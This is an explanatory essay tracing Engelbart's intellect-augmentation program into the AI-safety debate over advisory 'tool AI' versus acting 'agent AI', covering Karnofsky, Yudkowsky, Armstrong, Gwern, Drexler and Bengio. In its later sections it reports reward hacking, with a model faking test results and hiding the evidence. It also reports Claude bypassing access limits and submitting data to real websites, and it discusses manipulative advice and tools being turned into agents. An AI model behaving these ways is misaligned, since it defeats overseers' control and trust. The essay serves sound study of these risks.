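# Douglas Engelbart's augmentation of human intellect and the debate over tool AI and agent AI

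## Engelbart's program for making people more capable

Douglas Engelbart (1925–2013) was an American engineer who spent most of his career working on how computers could help people understand and solve problems that were beyond them. He is best known for the computer mouse and for a 1968 conference demonstration of his group's computer system. He had set out the plan behind both in a report for the Air Force, which he finished in October 1962 at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research laboratory in California. The report was about "augmenting" the human intellect, by which he meant improving the whole system of person, tools, language, methods and training so that a person could understand and solve more.

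Half a century later, writers on AI safety took up a related choice in discussing alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. Some favored "tool AI", which works out and displays options that people then accept, change or reject. The alternative was "agent AI", which works out what to do and then does it. Engelbart's report only partly fits the image of him as an early champion of tools, because he was friendlier to machine intelligence, and to machine control of a procedure, than his reputation suggests.

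In the Smithsonian's *Interview with Douglas Engelbart* (1994), Engelbart traced the idea for his program to the winter of 1950–51. He had just become engaged, had a steady job as an electrical engineer at an aeronautics laboratory, and noticed that he had no further goals. After a few months he settled on one: "improving mankind's capability for dealing with complexity and urgency". He reasoned that problems were growing faster than people's ability to cope with them, and that the widening gap made a global disaster more likely. He had never worked with a computer, but he had read a book about computers, and his Navy training as a radar technician had taught him that electronics could put anything on a screen.

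### The system he wanted to improve

Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, started from the claim that people are already augmented. Nobody gets through a committee meeting or a busy street on bare senses, memory and muscle. Culture supplies the rest, and he sorted what it supplies into four "augmentation means":

- artifacts, the physical objects people use, including those for handling symbols;
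- language, the way a person divides the world into concepts, with the symbols attached to them;
- methodology, the procedures and strategies a person uses to organize work toward a goal;
- training, which brings a person's skill with the other means to the point where they are of practical use.

Engelbart called a person equipped with all of these an H-LAM/T system, short for a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology in which he is Trained. If the whole system solves problems, then the whole system needs redesigning, and a new device may be worth little until language and habits change to exploit it. Engelbart's example was an imaginary typewriter with a stylus that copies any line of print the writer sweeps it across. At first it saves retyping. Then the writer starts to draft differently, putting down thoughts in any order because they are now easy to rearrange. More elaborate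 files then become practical to keep, and they make more elaborate procedures possible.

Engelbart also tied a pencil to a brick and wrote with it, to see what thinking might be like in a world with worse tools. Writing became slower and less precise, and his hand tired after two copies of a passage. He suggested that a civilization with only brick-pencils would have kept different records, argued less on paper and ended up with different concepts. This is a broad conclusion to draw from one small experiment. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, the condensed version of the report, Engelbart (1963) calls the framework tentative and cautions readers against taking it for a detailed prediction or a set of facts.

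### Processes, and who directs them

Engelbart distinguished three kinds of process within the system. An explicit-human process takes place entirely within a person's body and mind, an explicit-artifact process runs in an artifact without human intervention, and a composite process combines the two. Nearly all professional work is composite. For example, someone may plan and compose a short memo in his head and then type it on a typewriter, but he needs paper even to plan a long one.

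Producing a memo takes planning, composing, typing and distributing, each done in the right order and at the right time. Engelbart called the ability to coordinate such steps the executive capability. It covers planning, selecting and supervising, and it draws on habit, rules of thumb, prejudice and intuition as much as on method. He pictured it as a network of contractors, each of whom plans a job, writes specifications, hires subcontractors and checks their work, with "production workers" only at the very bottom. In practice one person does all the contractors' jobs in turn, usually without training for most of them, so time spent on planning and record keeping reduces the time left for the problem itself.

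This is why Engelbart wanted to automate some of the executive processes, which direct a person's other work. He wrote that a computer would bring significant gains even if it only made these processes more effective, because people could then give more time and thought to the work being directed. His approach differs from the usual picture of a human in the loop, which reserves supervision for a person who must approve or carry out a step before the process continues.

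Engelbart left the human in charge of the goals. The human's roles he listed included policy maker, goal setter, performance supervisor, work scheduler, clerk and janitor, and the system's purpose was to develop "the human's comprehension" and pursue "the human's goals". He also assumed that when a person takes the decisive step in solving a complex problem, it comes from their understanding at the time. Everything the system did beforehand was meant to build that understanding.

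### The architect and the clerk

In the report's best-known illustration, which comes early, an architect works at a display screen about three feet on a side, using a keyboard and a pointer to direct a computer that Engelbart called his "clerk". The architect has already thought of several layouts. He has the clerk show the hillside site in perspective, points to two spots, and reads off the distance and elevation between them. He enters a reference line, and an excavation appears in the hillside and changes twice. Then he specifies a six-inch slab floor and twelve-inch concrete walls eight feet high. A structure appears on the screen, and he studies it, looks up catalog data and adjusts the design.

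Later the architect checks whether sun glare from the windows could blind a driver on the road above. The clerk calculates that only one window will throw strong glare across the road, from 6:00 to 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect also has a list of the people who will use the building and what each does during the day, and the clerk combines these routines to find where traffic will be heavy and what the peak demand on the utilities will be. At the end the design goes onto a tape with the reasoning behind it, so that another architect, a builder or the client can explore it and add notes.

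By the later definition, this computer clerk is a tool. The architect chooses each question, and the computer returns a view, a number or a revised drawing. It reports glare from a window but doesn't move the window. Yet it does some work, such as reshaping the excavation, without anyone inspecting each step, and the architect judges the result on the screen.

### The computer "in the executive seat"

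In a longer and stranger illustration that follows, "Joe", an experienced user of an augmentation system some years in the future, demonstrates it to the reader and talks about his working life. Joe is fictional, so his reports of success are not evidence that such a system would work, but they are good evidence of what Engelbart wanted, which goes well beyond the architect's clerk.

Joe's computer interrupts him with questions about how his work is going and uses the answers to rate his methods. He spends about five minutes of every hour on this feedback, and it nearly always changes how he approaches the next hour. The computer is also learning to point out when a plan might need changing. It tests new statements in an argument for inconsistency and redundancy. Joe's group also calls this machine the Clerk, and Joe considers it an intelligent helper, though much less intelligent than any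 human they would hire.

To explain the division of labor, Joe describes an inventor with a specialist helper who is superb at following complex rules but has no larger view. The helper works through a long procedure alone until he reaches a step that is too big for him. He then gives the inventor enough information to take that step, and continues. Such steps often lie deep inside a routine whose overall nature neither of them has to understand. The person supplies judgment when the helper needs it, rather than supervising with knowledge of what the whole procedure is for.

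In one striking passage, Joe has described a new category and wants a name and a definition for it. He starts a procedure, and the computer then controls the sequence of steps. It displays a statement with two adjectives below it and a graduated line between them. Joe consults his notes and marks a point on the line, and the computer selects the next question based on his answer. Joe remarks that the computer is "now in the executive seat". After little more than a minute, the screen shows suggested names, a memory aid, a list of neighboring categories and a definition in a special formal language. Joe doesn't need to know the rules of the analysis. He can take the definition apart and try to improve it, although he says the procedure now produces definitions that are hard to improve.

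Here the machine chose the steps and the person responded to its prompts, even though Engelbart's program was meant to empower people. Engelbart presented this as a convenience. He could do so because Joe called for the procedure, its scope was tiny, and it produced only a definition that Joe could throw away. Elsewhere in the demonstration, Engelbart insisted that people must be free to change their minds at almost any point and that users should be able to build and modify their own computer procedures. Some critics held that a practical system should not require its users to program. Joe likened this to saying that the owner of a home workshop can't be required to know how to adjust his tools.

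### Engelbart and artificial intelligence

Describing Engelbart as an opponent of AI is too simple, because he named it among the disciplines from which augmentation research should borrow, alongside psychology, display technology and management science. He expected considerable value from the programming languages that Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI, had devised for simulating human thought.

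During the study, people joked that Engelbart was after an "intelligence amplifier", a term he credited to the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. He first rejected the term, then accepted it without claiming to raise anyone's native intelligence, on the understanding that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole H-LAM/T system. In that sense, he wrote, the development of "artificial intelligence" had been "going on for centuries", since every improvement in language, tools and methods had added a synthetic layer to what evolution provided. He used the phrase much more broadly than AI researchers did, and was not endorsing their program.

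Engelbart disagreed with AI researchers about timing. He argued that work on augmentation could start at once, without waiting for computers to become more intelligent, bigger or faster, though he would welcome smarter machines when they came. As he remembered it, the resistance came mostly from the AI side. In the Stanford Oral History Project's *Douglas Engelbart* (1987), he recalled trying to interest Newell's group, whose attitude was that if machines became smart enough, there would be no reason to build anything special for people. In the same interview, he was asked about ARPA, the Pentagon research agency that had funded both his work and AI research, and he praised it for supporting AI over many years. He said AI "still has to prove itself in the world", but immediately added that he was not commenting on whether it would. He was recalling events from a quarter of a century earlier,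 but his remarks do not sound hostile to AI.

The sharper contrast comes largely from the technology reporter John Markoff. In a 2011 *New York Times* essay, which Directly's *Revisiting Engelbart's Collective IQ in the Era of AI* quotes, he described two Pentagon-financed laboratories on either side of Stanford University, one working to replace the human mind and the other, Engelbart's, to augment it. He called this AI versus IA, for "intelligence augmentation". According to the interviewer in Robohub's *Turning the lens on robotics reporting*, his book *Machines of Loving Grace* opens with the same tension and sets Engelbart against the AI pioneer John McCarthy. The contrast seems fair as a description of two research communities, and it matches what Engelbart remembered of Newell. But it describes the designs poorly, since Joe's Clerk would have needed a good deal of AI.

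J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who ran ARPA's computing office and funded Engelbart from 1963, held a view that fits neither of Markoff's two camps. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) foresaw a partnership in which "men will set the goals" and formulate the hypotheses. But he was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone", and he called the period of partnership a "fairly long interim". An Air Force study group had guessed that machines alone could not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, although he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Engelbart credited Licklider with the clearest general case for working with modern computers in this way. Engelbart's own outlook was more open-ended, as he expected improvements to the human system to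 continue until every contributing discipline had come to a standstill.

### Four questions for comparing the positions

The 1962 report is about human effectiveness. It does not discuss machines with goals of their own or how to keep such machines safe. Any link between augmentation and alignment comes from later readers. Four questions help compare Engelbart with the later writers without attributing their arguments to him: who sets the goal, who chooses the steps, who acts, and what improves over time.

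Engelbart assumed that a person sets the goal. He did not defend this assumption, since nothing else in his system could have set the goal.

The person and the computer share the choice of steps. The architect makes nearly all the choices himself, while Joe lets the computer make them within procedures that he has started and can abandon. Engelbart wanted the computer to make more of the choices wherever that freed human attention.

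Both parties carry out steps inside the system, so who is acting is clear only in the world outside it. In Engelbart's examples, people act there, since the clerk's work ends at the drawing and someone else will build the house. Engelbart noted that the outside world can exchange energy with the artifact as well as with the individual. He set this exchange with the artifact aside because he was concerned with what happens inside the system, but much of the later debate is about it.

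Engelbart aimed to improve the whole H-LAM/T system, including the person's own understanding. He wanted each gain to help produce the next, a loop he called bootstrapping, with programmers as its first users. His definition of augmentation includes both better comprehension and better solutions, and in 1962 it was natural to expect the two to improve together. A machine that delivered better solutions while its user understood less would meet only half of the definition, which includes no rule for weighing one half against the other.

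## Karnofsky's case for AI that advises and does not act

Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and people kept asking him about the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit now known as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which he posted on the discussion site LessWrong in May 2012, Karnofsky declined to recommend the institute, partly because it seemed to have ignored the difference between a tool and an agent.

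The institute expected an AGI to have a utility function, a rule that scores states of the world, and to reshape the world to raise the score. Its researchers therefore wanted to work out a "Friendly" utility function, one in reasonable harmony with what humans want, before anyone built such a machine. Karnofsky asked readers to imagine the best case, in which the institute has a formal argument that its design is Friendly, a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people have checked it, and someone switches the machine on. Even then, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome at over 90%. The proof might be wrong, or it might prove the wrong thing, as often happens in cryptography. The designers might faithfully encode values that lead to catastrophe. Or the machine's model of the world might have a flaw that shows up only after the machine has changed a great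 deal. Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the number, which mostly reflected his view that complex plans fail when nobody can test them along the way.

### Displaying an answer or carrying it out

Karnofsky based his alternative on Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and shows the best one on a map. A user who dislikes the route can change a setting and look at another.

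Karnofsky generalized this into two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating, from a fixed body of data, which action would most increase a chosen quantity. An agent then executes that action, while a tool displays it in a form people can follow, along with its likely intermediate effects and other high-scoring options. Programmers can replace "execute" with "display" wherever the calculation can be separated from the execution, and Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software allowed this. IBM's Watson had spoken its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could as easily have listed its top candidates with a score for each.

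The institute had discussed a similar-sounding idea, the "oracle", usually as an AI with its own goals that people confine in a box and make answer questions. Karnofsky said that his tool needed no box, because it would have no goals and so no motive to escape. It might misread a question and rank a bad option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception. His case depends heavily on this claim, because the tool's safety is supposed to come from how it works rather than from a box that could fail.

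Karnofsky doubted two widespread views that he expected to be raised as objections, namely that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code and that such a program would inevitably become an agent. He argued that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool. He also expected that any software capable of this would already be powerful enough to be very useful.

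Others pointed out that a tool needs data to score options well, and that gathering data is itself an action. Karnofsky's tool would work with the data it has and, if more would help, display what to collect and why. He allowed it a predetermined set of safe, simple actions, such as querying Google. He also expected people to drop particular steps of human review once experience showed that the process worked.

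The last objection was that rival teams would build agents anyway, to get ahead. Karnofsky replied that a programmer reckless enough to do that would not take the time to install a Friendly utility function either, so the remedy was to use security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair point against the institute's research program, though it does nothing about the race itself.

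Karnofsky hoped that running an AGI as a tool would let people experiment and eventually develop a safe agent. He also recognized that tools could be dangerous. A year earlier, in an email debate with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute, he had conceded that a "Google Maps AGI" would be "an enormously dangerous entity", because it would help its users get whatever they wanted (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). He expected that the first reckless and unethical person to switch one on would probably win control of the world. The safety he claimed for tools was therefore limited to protecting users from being tricked or overruled by the machine, and did not cover harm that users might do with it.

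### Readable output and a more capable reader

Karnofsky's tool, like Engelbart's clerk, leaves the decision with a person. Karnofsky requires only that this person be able to read the display and reject what it proposes. A driver can use Google Maps that way for years without learning the city, and nothing in Karnofsky's argument implies that this is a failure. Engelbart also wanted people's understanding to grow, so he would have considered it at least a partial failure.

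Karnofsky instead wanted people to be able to catch a bad plan before it did any damage. But how well people understand the plans matters for safety too. If the plans become more intricate and people's understanding doesn't improve, they end up approving more and more of them on trust.

### What the calculating step involves

In the emails to Tallinn, Karnofsky described the program he had in mind. One function determines what the user wants. A loop then goes through all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each and keeps the one with the highest score, and a final function reports that action. He thought that only the prediction function had to surpass what people and computers could already do, and he treated it as a formula that takes an action and some data and returns a forecast. People would get the formula by working out how the human brain makes predictions and running the same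 method on better hardware. Tallinn objected that Karnofsky was hiding every potential problem inside this function. He put the probability of the whole scenario at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%. The scenario required that the first AGI be of this kind, that its calculations have no side effects, and that nobody use it to build another kind of AGI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, developed the same complaint in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). No planner can check all possible actions. Anyone can work out where a sequence of moves on a Rubik's Cube leads, but by Yudkowsky's account researchers took about thirty years to establish that 20 moves are always enough and sometimes necessary. To outdo people at problems like this, a machine would have to do original research and write its own programs. Karnofsky's word "calculate" therefore covers an open-ended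 process of invention, and he had given no argument that such a process would be as safe as a route search.

Yudkowsky thought that a "planning oracle", his name for Karnofsky's tool, might be the right thing to build, but that building it safely would take nearly the same skills as building a Friendly agent. He also denied that software normally works by making suggestions. Cars adjust their fuel mix and computers reallocate memory without asking anyone, and people overlook such programs because they never see them. He questioned the 90% figure too, asking how Karnofsky could know in advance that a hundred careful experts would miss something. That seems a good objection to the number, but Karnofsky's case needs only the weaker claim that tools are safer than agents.

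### Whether people can judge what they see

Much of Yudkowsky's reply concerned how a tool AI would display its advice to the user. If the chess computer Deep Blue advises moving a pawn and its user asks why, the full answer is a search through billions of positions. After taking a dozen such answers on trust, the user might require plans to be understandable, and the machine would then be optimizing the user's reaction as well. Yudkowsky borrowed an example of this from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine answers that he will certainly die soon. In despair he kills himself, which makes the prediction true and eliminates the disease at no cost.

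Karnofsky responded in the comments with a procedure based on AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal reward-seeking agent. The program would compute the best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, using fixed routines that did not maximize anything. It would contain no code for carrying the policy out. People would study the result, adjust the program and rerun it until the policy looked safe. They would then implement the policy by other means, and automate more only after the program had proved reliable.

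Yudkowsky replied that AIXI was a poor basis for this. It forecasts its next sensory input by combining a vast number of possible programs, and nobody can tell which parts of them stand for a house or a person. He added that a question about a plan's effects has no neutral answer. If two plans rescue his grandmother from a burning house, but one destroys her music collection, a summary should mention the music. But every plan has countless effects, and a summarizing program has to leave out nearly all of them, so its designers must already have specified what people care about.

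Karnofsky granted that this was hard, but said that software developers solved such problems all the time. He couldn't make sense of Google Maps' raw calculations either, but he could still get what he needed from the route map. Yudkowsky countered that the output of the winning Netflix Prize entry, a blend of 107 algorithms for recommending films, is much harder to explain. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good interfaces for explaining it. He also asked for real cases in which developers had needed to prove software safe before running it, and another reader suggested cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation code.

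The Google Maps comparison has a weakness that neither of them discussed at length. Drivers know where they want to go, and they find out within the hour if a route is bad, with little harm done. Karnofsky's confidence in displays comes from software of this sort, so it applies best to advice that people can try out on a small scale and poorly to a plan for a whole economy.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expanded on the point about omissions in *Tools versus agents* (2012). He argued that a lethal plan for ending human suffering would look like a series of ordinary steps, such as funding a laboratory or emailing a politician, and people would depend on the tool's summary to learn where the steps led. He concluded that writing good summaries was "nearly the entirety of the problem". Having the tool offer several summaries would not solve it,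 because people could not pick the best one without already knowing what the summaries were about. He thought that training the tool on toy problems and making spot checks would be better than nothing.

### Plans that give the tool more power

Armstrong also argued that a superintelligent tool would produce seductive plans. A plan that people abandon halfway achieves little and scores low, so the top-ranked plans would be ones that nobody wants to stop, at least until it is too late. Commenters on his post replied that this depends on whether the tool scores each action by what would happen if people carried it out, or each message by what would happen after people read it. Only the second method rewards wording that manipulates the reader, and Karnofsky's instructions plainly call for the first. This seems to answer much of the worry about deception, though a tool that scores actions would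 still favor plans that are hard to interrupt.

Karnofsky's case does not answer a simpler argument that Armstrong made two years later, in *Tools want to become agents* (2014). A good plan makes the best use of the resources at hand, and the most capable resource the user has may be the AI itself. For almost any goal, then, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan might do this less openly, by leading people to keep consulting the tool and following its advice, with much the same effect. The only safeguard is for the user to reject the plan. The paper's title is misleading in one respect, since the argument works even if the tool wants nothing and describes its plan honestly.

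In 2011, Tallinn had pointed out that anyone could turn such a tool into an agent by connecting it to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the best next step and carries out the answer. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably be easy, but expected people to hold back until they were very confident that it was safe. He wrote that Google Maps doesn't drive the car unless someone hooks the car up to it, which was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He was wrong to expect this restraint, because AI companies now routinely connect their models to programs that carry out the models' answers.

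### When training replaces programming

Karnofsky had imagined programmers writing the calculating step and the display step separately, but today's developers train their systems instead of writing either step by hand. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made this the center of their restatement in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AIs are "grown, not crafted", they wrote, and training them to be more effective makes them more driven and more like agents, even if developers want a docile tool. One of their examples was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model released by Anthropic in 2025, which sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values without solving the problem. Some users reported that it hid the evidence in other files. Nobody at Anthropic had asked for this behavior, and Yudkowsky and Soares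 believed that the training had rewarded cheating that went undetected.

A few incidents can't establish that drive grows with effectiveness. The model was also working as an agent, editing code, so the case doesn't show that a system connected only to a screen would start to act. The case does weaken Karnofsky's assurance that the display will be honest. When developers train a model on people's approval of its answers, they select messages by how readers react, which rewards manipulation. Developers can still prevent the model from executing anything, but they can no longer cite the program's instructions as a reason to trust what it displays.

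In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the machine learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and their co-authors divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the range of things a system can do in the world) and goal-directedness. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities is not, although one that puts double weight on one category has a preference. They argue that a system needs all three to pose the risk of humans losing control. Karnofsky's switch from "execute" to "display" removes most of the affordances. He assumed that goal-directedness would be absent too, but that doesn't follow when developers train their systems.

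The team's "Scientist AI" is designed to have no goals. One part generates theories of cause and effect to explain the data. The other takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true. The training objective has a single best solution, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader. Users can avoid self-fulfilling forecasts by asking about a hypothetical world in which the system doesn't exist. Scientist AI does less than Karnofsky's tool, since its basic job is to estimate probabilities rather than search for the best action. The team also wants to use it as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

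Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that real training only approximates the ideal solution, and the worse the approximation, the weaker the promise of honesty. They also acknowledge that someone could keep asking the system what an agent would do, carry out the answers and feed back the results, as in the master program Tallinn described fourteen years earlier. Their defenses are a guardrail built from a second copy of the system, along with security measures, laws and treaties. The paper sets out a research plan, so researchers still have to show that the design works.

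Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, which builds agents. In an interview recorded in July 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he gave roughly even odds that AI will go well even if humanity remains reckless. He wasn't revising his figure of over 90%, which was about a single all-powerful machine released without experiments. Nor can we tell from these odds how he would now compare tools with agents.

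### Taking away the power to act

Anthropic recently tried the simplest part of Karnofsky's remedy. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published on October 9, describes cases in which Claude got around access restrictions or submitted information to real websites when it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found did very little harm.

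This step is appealing because it requires no theory of why the model misbehaved. A model without a connection can't submit a form, whether by mistake or on purpose. But people have to make sure that the connection is really gone. In the earlier incidents reviewed in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests that were supposed to run offline but were online because of a misconfiguration.

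The October cases also count against Karnofsky's exception for data collection, which allowed a tool to run simple, approved queries by itself. Some of the cases Anthropic described began with Claude retrieving information, and it exceeded the limits on what it could retrieve or how. In practice, permission to read the web also allowed Claude to act on it. A tool that used only data its users supplied would avoid this, but its answers would go out of date.

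None of this tests the other half of Karnofsky's claim, that a machine which only displays its conclusions has no reason to mislead. Cutting off a model's web access doesn't change what it says, and Anthropic's account of the model's actions on websites doesn't measure how often it would slant a plan that a person then carried out. Both misconduct on a website and slanted advice leave a record that investigators can search later, but only someone who understands the subject well enough will recognize the slant in the advice.

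## Whether autonomous agents will displace tools

Cutting off a model's web access also makes it less useful, and a competitor may leave the connection on. Karnofsky trusted security measures to stop people who raced ahead with agents. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who publishes as Gwern, thought that this race would decide whether agents displace tools. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay he posted in 2016 and has revised since, he argues that agents will beat tools because they get more done when they don't have to wait for a person, and become more intelligent because they can choose what to learn from.

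### The person as the slowest step

The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a whole process gains when someone speeds up part of it. Suppose people account for a share h of the time a task takes, and a machine now does the rest s times faster than before. Then:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

As s grows, the speed-up approaches 1/h. However good the machine becomes, the task can go at most twice as fast if people take half the time, and at most ten times as fast if they take 10% of it. Gwern applies this to high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and a firm that waits for human approval loses the trade. He was therefore not very surprised when Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour in 2012 because of faulty software. No firm of that kind could have many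 people approving trades and stay profitable, so nobody could step in quickly.

The formula also explains why the pressure to remove people increases as machines improve. If people account for 10% of the time a task takes, removing them saves 10%. Once the machine works 100 times faster, the same human step takes up about 92% of the new total. A manager might then drop the step even if the machine's judgment is somewhat worse.

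But Amdahl's law applies to steps that must happen in sequence. Ten reviewers can check ten pieces of work at once, and a firm can check a sample or have someone approve a week's plan instead of every step in it. Each of these reduces h while keeping a person somewhere in the process. Review time also matters less when other delays are much longer. A hospital takes years to build, so removing the architect's week of review would hardly change the opening date. The argument is strongest where seconds decide who wins, as in trading or air combat.

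Gwern's best historical case is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players who were not even grandmasters let the programs do most of the playing and added a good deal by choosing among the suggested moves. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because the human on the other team made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square. People now mainly prepare opening moves before the game. This is convincing evidence that programs should choose the steps when the goal is fixed and they can practice without limit. It has little bearing on who should set the goal, because chess players all agree on what counts as winning.

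He also points out that human error now causes most airline accidents, and he doubts that pilots make flights safer on balance. Accident figures aren't enough to judge this, because they count the crashes pilots caused but not the ones they prevented.

Gwern also responds to Karnofsky's favorite example, Google Maps, arguing that people want to reach their destination without driving, rather than get good advice on how to drive there. He accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many copies failing together could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

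### Learning by choosing what to learn from

The argument from intelligence is less familiar. Suppose an engineer wants to know the temperature at which a seal fails, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, and each test shows only whether the seal held at one temperature. Testing at every degree takes about 100 tests. If she always tests the midpoint of the remaining range, the range shrinks to 50 degrees, then 25, and is less than one degree wide after seven tests. For ten times the precision, the first method takes about 1,000 tests and the second takes ten. In general, finding the threshold to within a fraction ε of the range takes about 1/ε tests with the first method and about log₂(1/ε) with the second. Gwern cites the same contrast from a 2010 survey of active learning, a branch of machine learning in which the program chooses which examples people label. The contrast describes a best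 case, with a single threshold and no errors in the labels.

He finds similar choices at every level of a modern AI system. A neural network can select which parts of its input to focus on and how long to keep computing. Its training program can select the examples and the size of each adjustment, and another program can design the network itself. Systems that act in the world can also run experiments. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in human games and then became superhuman by playing against itself. A program trained only on recordings of random robot arm movements would have little to learn from, because the recordings would contain almost no successful grips, whereas a program that controls the arm can repeat and vary its best attempt so far.

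Gwern counts all of these choices as actions, which is a very broad use of the word. A translation program that concentrates on some words more than others isn't acting in the world on anyone's behalf. A program can also get well-chosen data without acting. Karnofsky's tool was supposed to display what data to collect, and it could direct all seven seal tests that way. But those seven tests have to be run in order, because each depends on the result of the last, while a technician could run the 100 evenly spaced tests in a single batch. If someone needs a day to carry out each request, the seven tests take a week. Much of the agent's advantage in learning is therefore its advantage in speed.

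In the essay, Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, and better wherever action helps. An agent can always decline to act and only communicate, in which case it works as a tool. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a horizon long enough for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses.

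The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but developers have only the systems that training produces, and a trained agent may act when it should have declined. An agent with more possible actions can also do harm in more ways, and the proof doesn't limit how often it will do so. The proof also leaves out cost. Gwern says agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train, so a buyer with a fixed budget might do better with a tool.

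The computer scientist Boaz Barak, replying to Gwern, argued that AI systems get most of their capability from learning to predict fixed data. In a system such as GPT-3.5, he wrote, developers used 99.9% of the computation to train a model to predict the next piece of text, then added a light "adapter" that made it a useful chatbot. Barak accepts that people will build agents and doesn't insist on keeping a human in every loop, but he expects agents to get most of their intelligence from a large model that isn't an agent.

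This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence has to come from acting, but GPT-3.5 is an old system. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a much later model, lists both text prediction and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it does, as sources of the model's abilities. Barak's point also doesn't answer the economic argument against tools. If a light adapter can turn a predictor into something else, turning it into an agent takes little work. Gwern himself was struck by how well GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, could imitate an agent.

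### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, has made the fullest case against expecting one all-purpose agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that general AI could take the form of Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a growing collection of systems that each do a bounded task with bounded time and resources. In his main example, a translation system could have superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology and use all of it to translate a text, after which its job would be over. Optimizing the system for quality and efficiency would make it less likely to do anything else, because doing so would waste computation.

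In Drexler's account, a collection of narrow services can be as capable as a general agent because one of the services develops new ones. Drexler (2019) summarized this in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a January 2019 workshop, as "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI". If a client brings a task that no existing system can do, the development services interpret the request, ask for clarification, suggest designs, and build and test a system. That system might well be an agent, since Drexler regards agents as one class of product among others, which people order when a task calls for one.

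Eric Drexler explains how AI could speed up its own development without a self-improving agent. AI research consists of tasks that people do, and AI can automate more of them as it advances. Better algorithms help to produce still better algorithms, although no system rewrites itself. One of his examples is the automated design of neural networks by Barret Zoph and colleagues in 2017. Gwern cites the same work as evidence that agency is an advantage. Their disagreement is therefore partly about whether a program that searches through designs and picks one is an agent.

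Drexler also answers the objection, based on Amdahl's law, that human involvement would limit how fast AI systems can work. He argues that basic research on algorithms could run very fast with little human participation, because its results are building blocks that nobody has yet put to use. Applications need human guidance, but he doesn't count this as a delay, because guidance is how the client gets the right product. He also sees little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions, as opposed to tactical ones, to machines. A self-modifying agent would add risk and no value if services can do everything it could.

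The answer works better for research than for trading or war, where the deployed system itself has to compete. Drexler's report also has a chapter on the risks of services themselves, which include helping people build dangerous agents, empowering bad actors, and enabling addictive applications. He described the framework as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", so parts of it could still hold as advice even if the forecast was wrong.

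### Who holds the goals

In CAIS, the goals belong to the many people who order services, and no system or person holds a goal for the whole. Drexler expects the services to consult clients and users, with help from models that predict what people would approve or disapprove of. These models could learn from human opinions recorded in news, law, fiction and advice columns.

Like Drexler, Engelbart left the goals to people, and his network of contractors resembles Drexler's services that coordinate other services. But Engelbart wanted to free the person to think harder about the problem, while Drexler's clients get a finished result and don't need to understand it any better than a patient understands a drug. Engelbart also meant his loop of improvement to include the users, whereas Drexler's includes only the technology, so people using CAIS would still choose what to ask for but wouldn't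 become better at choosing.

### Whether the services would stay separate

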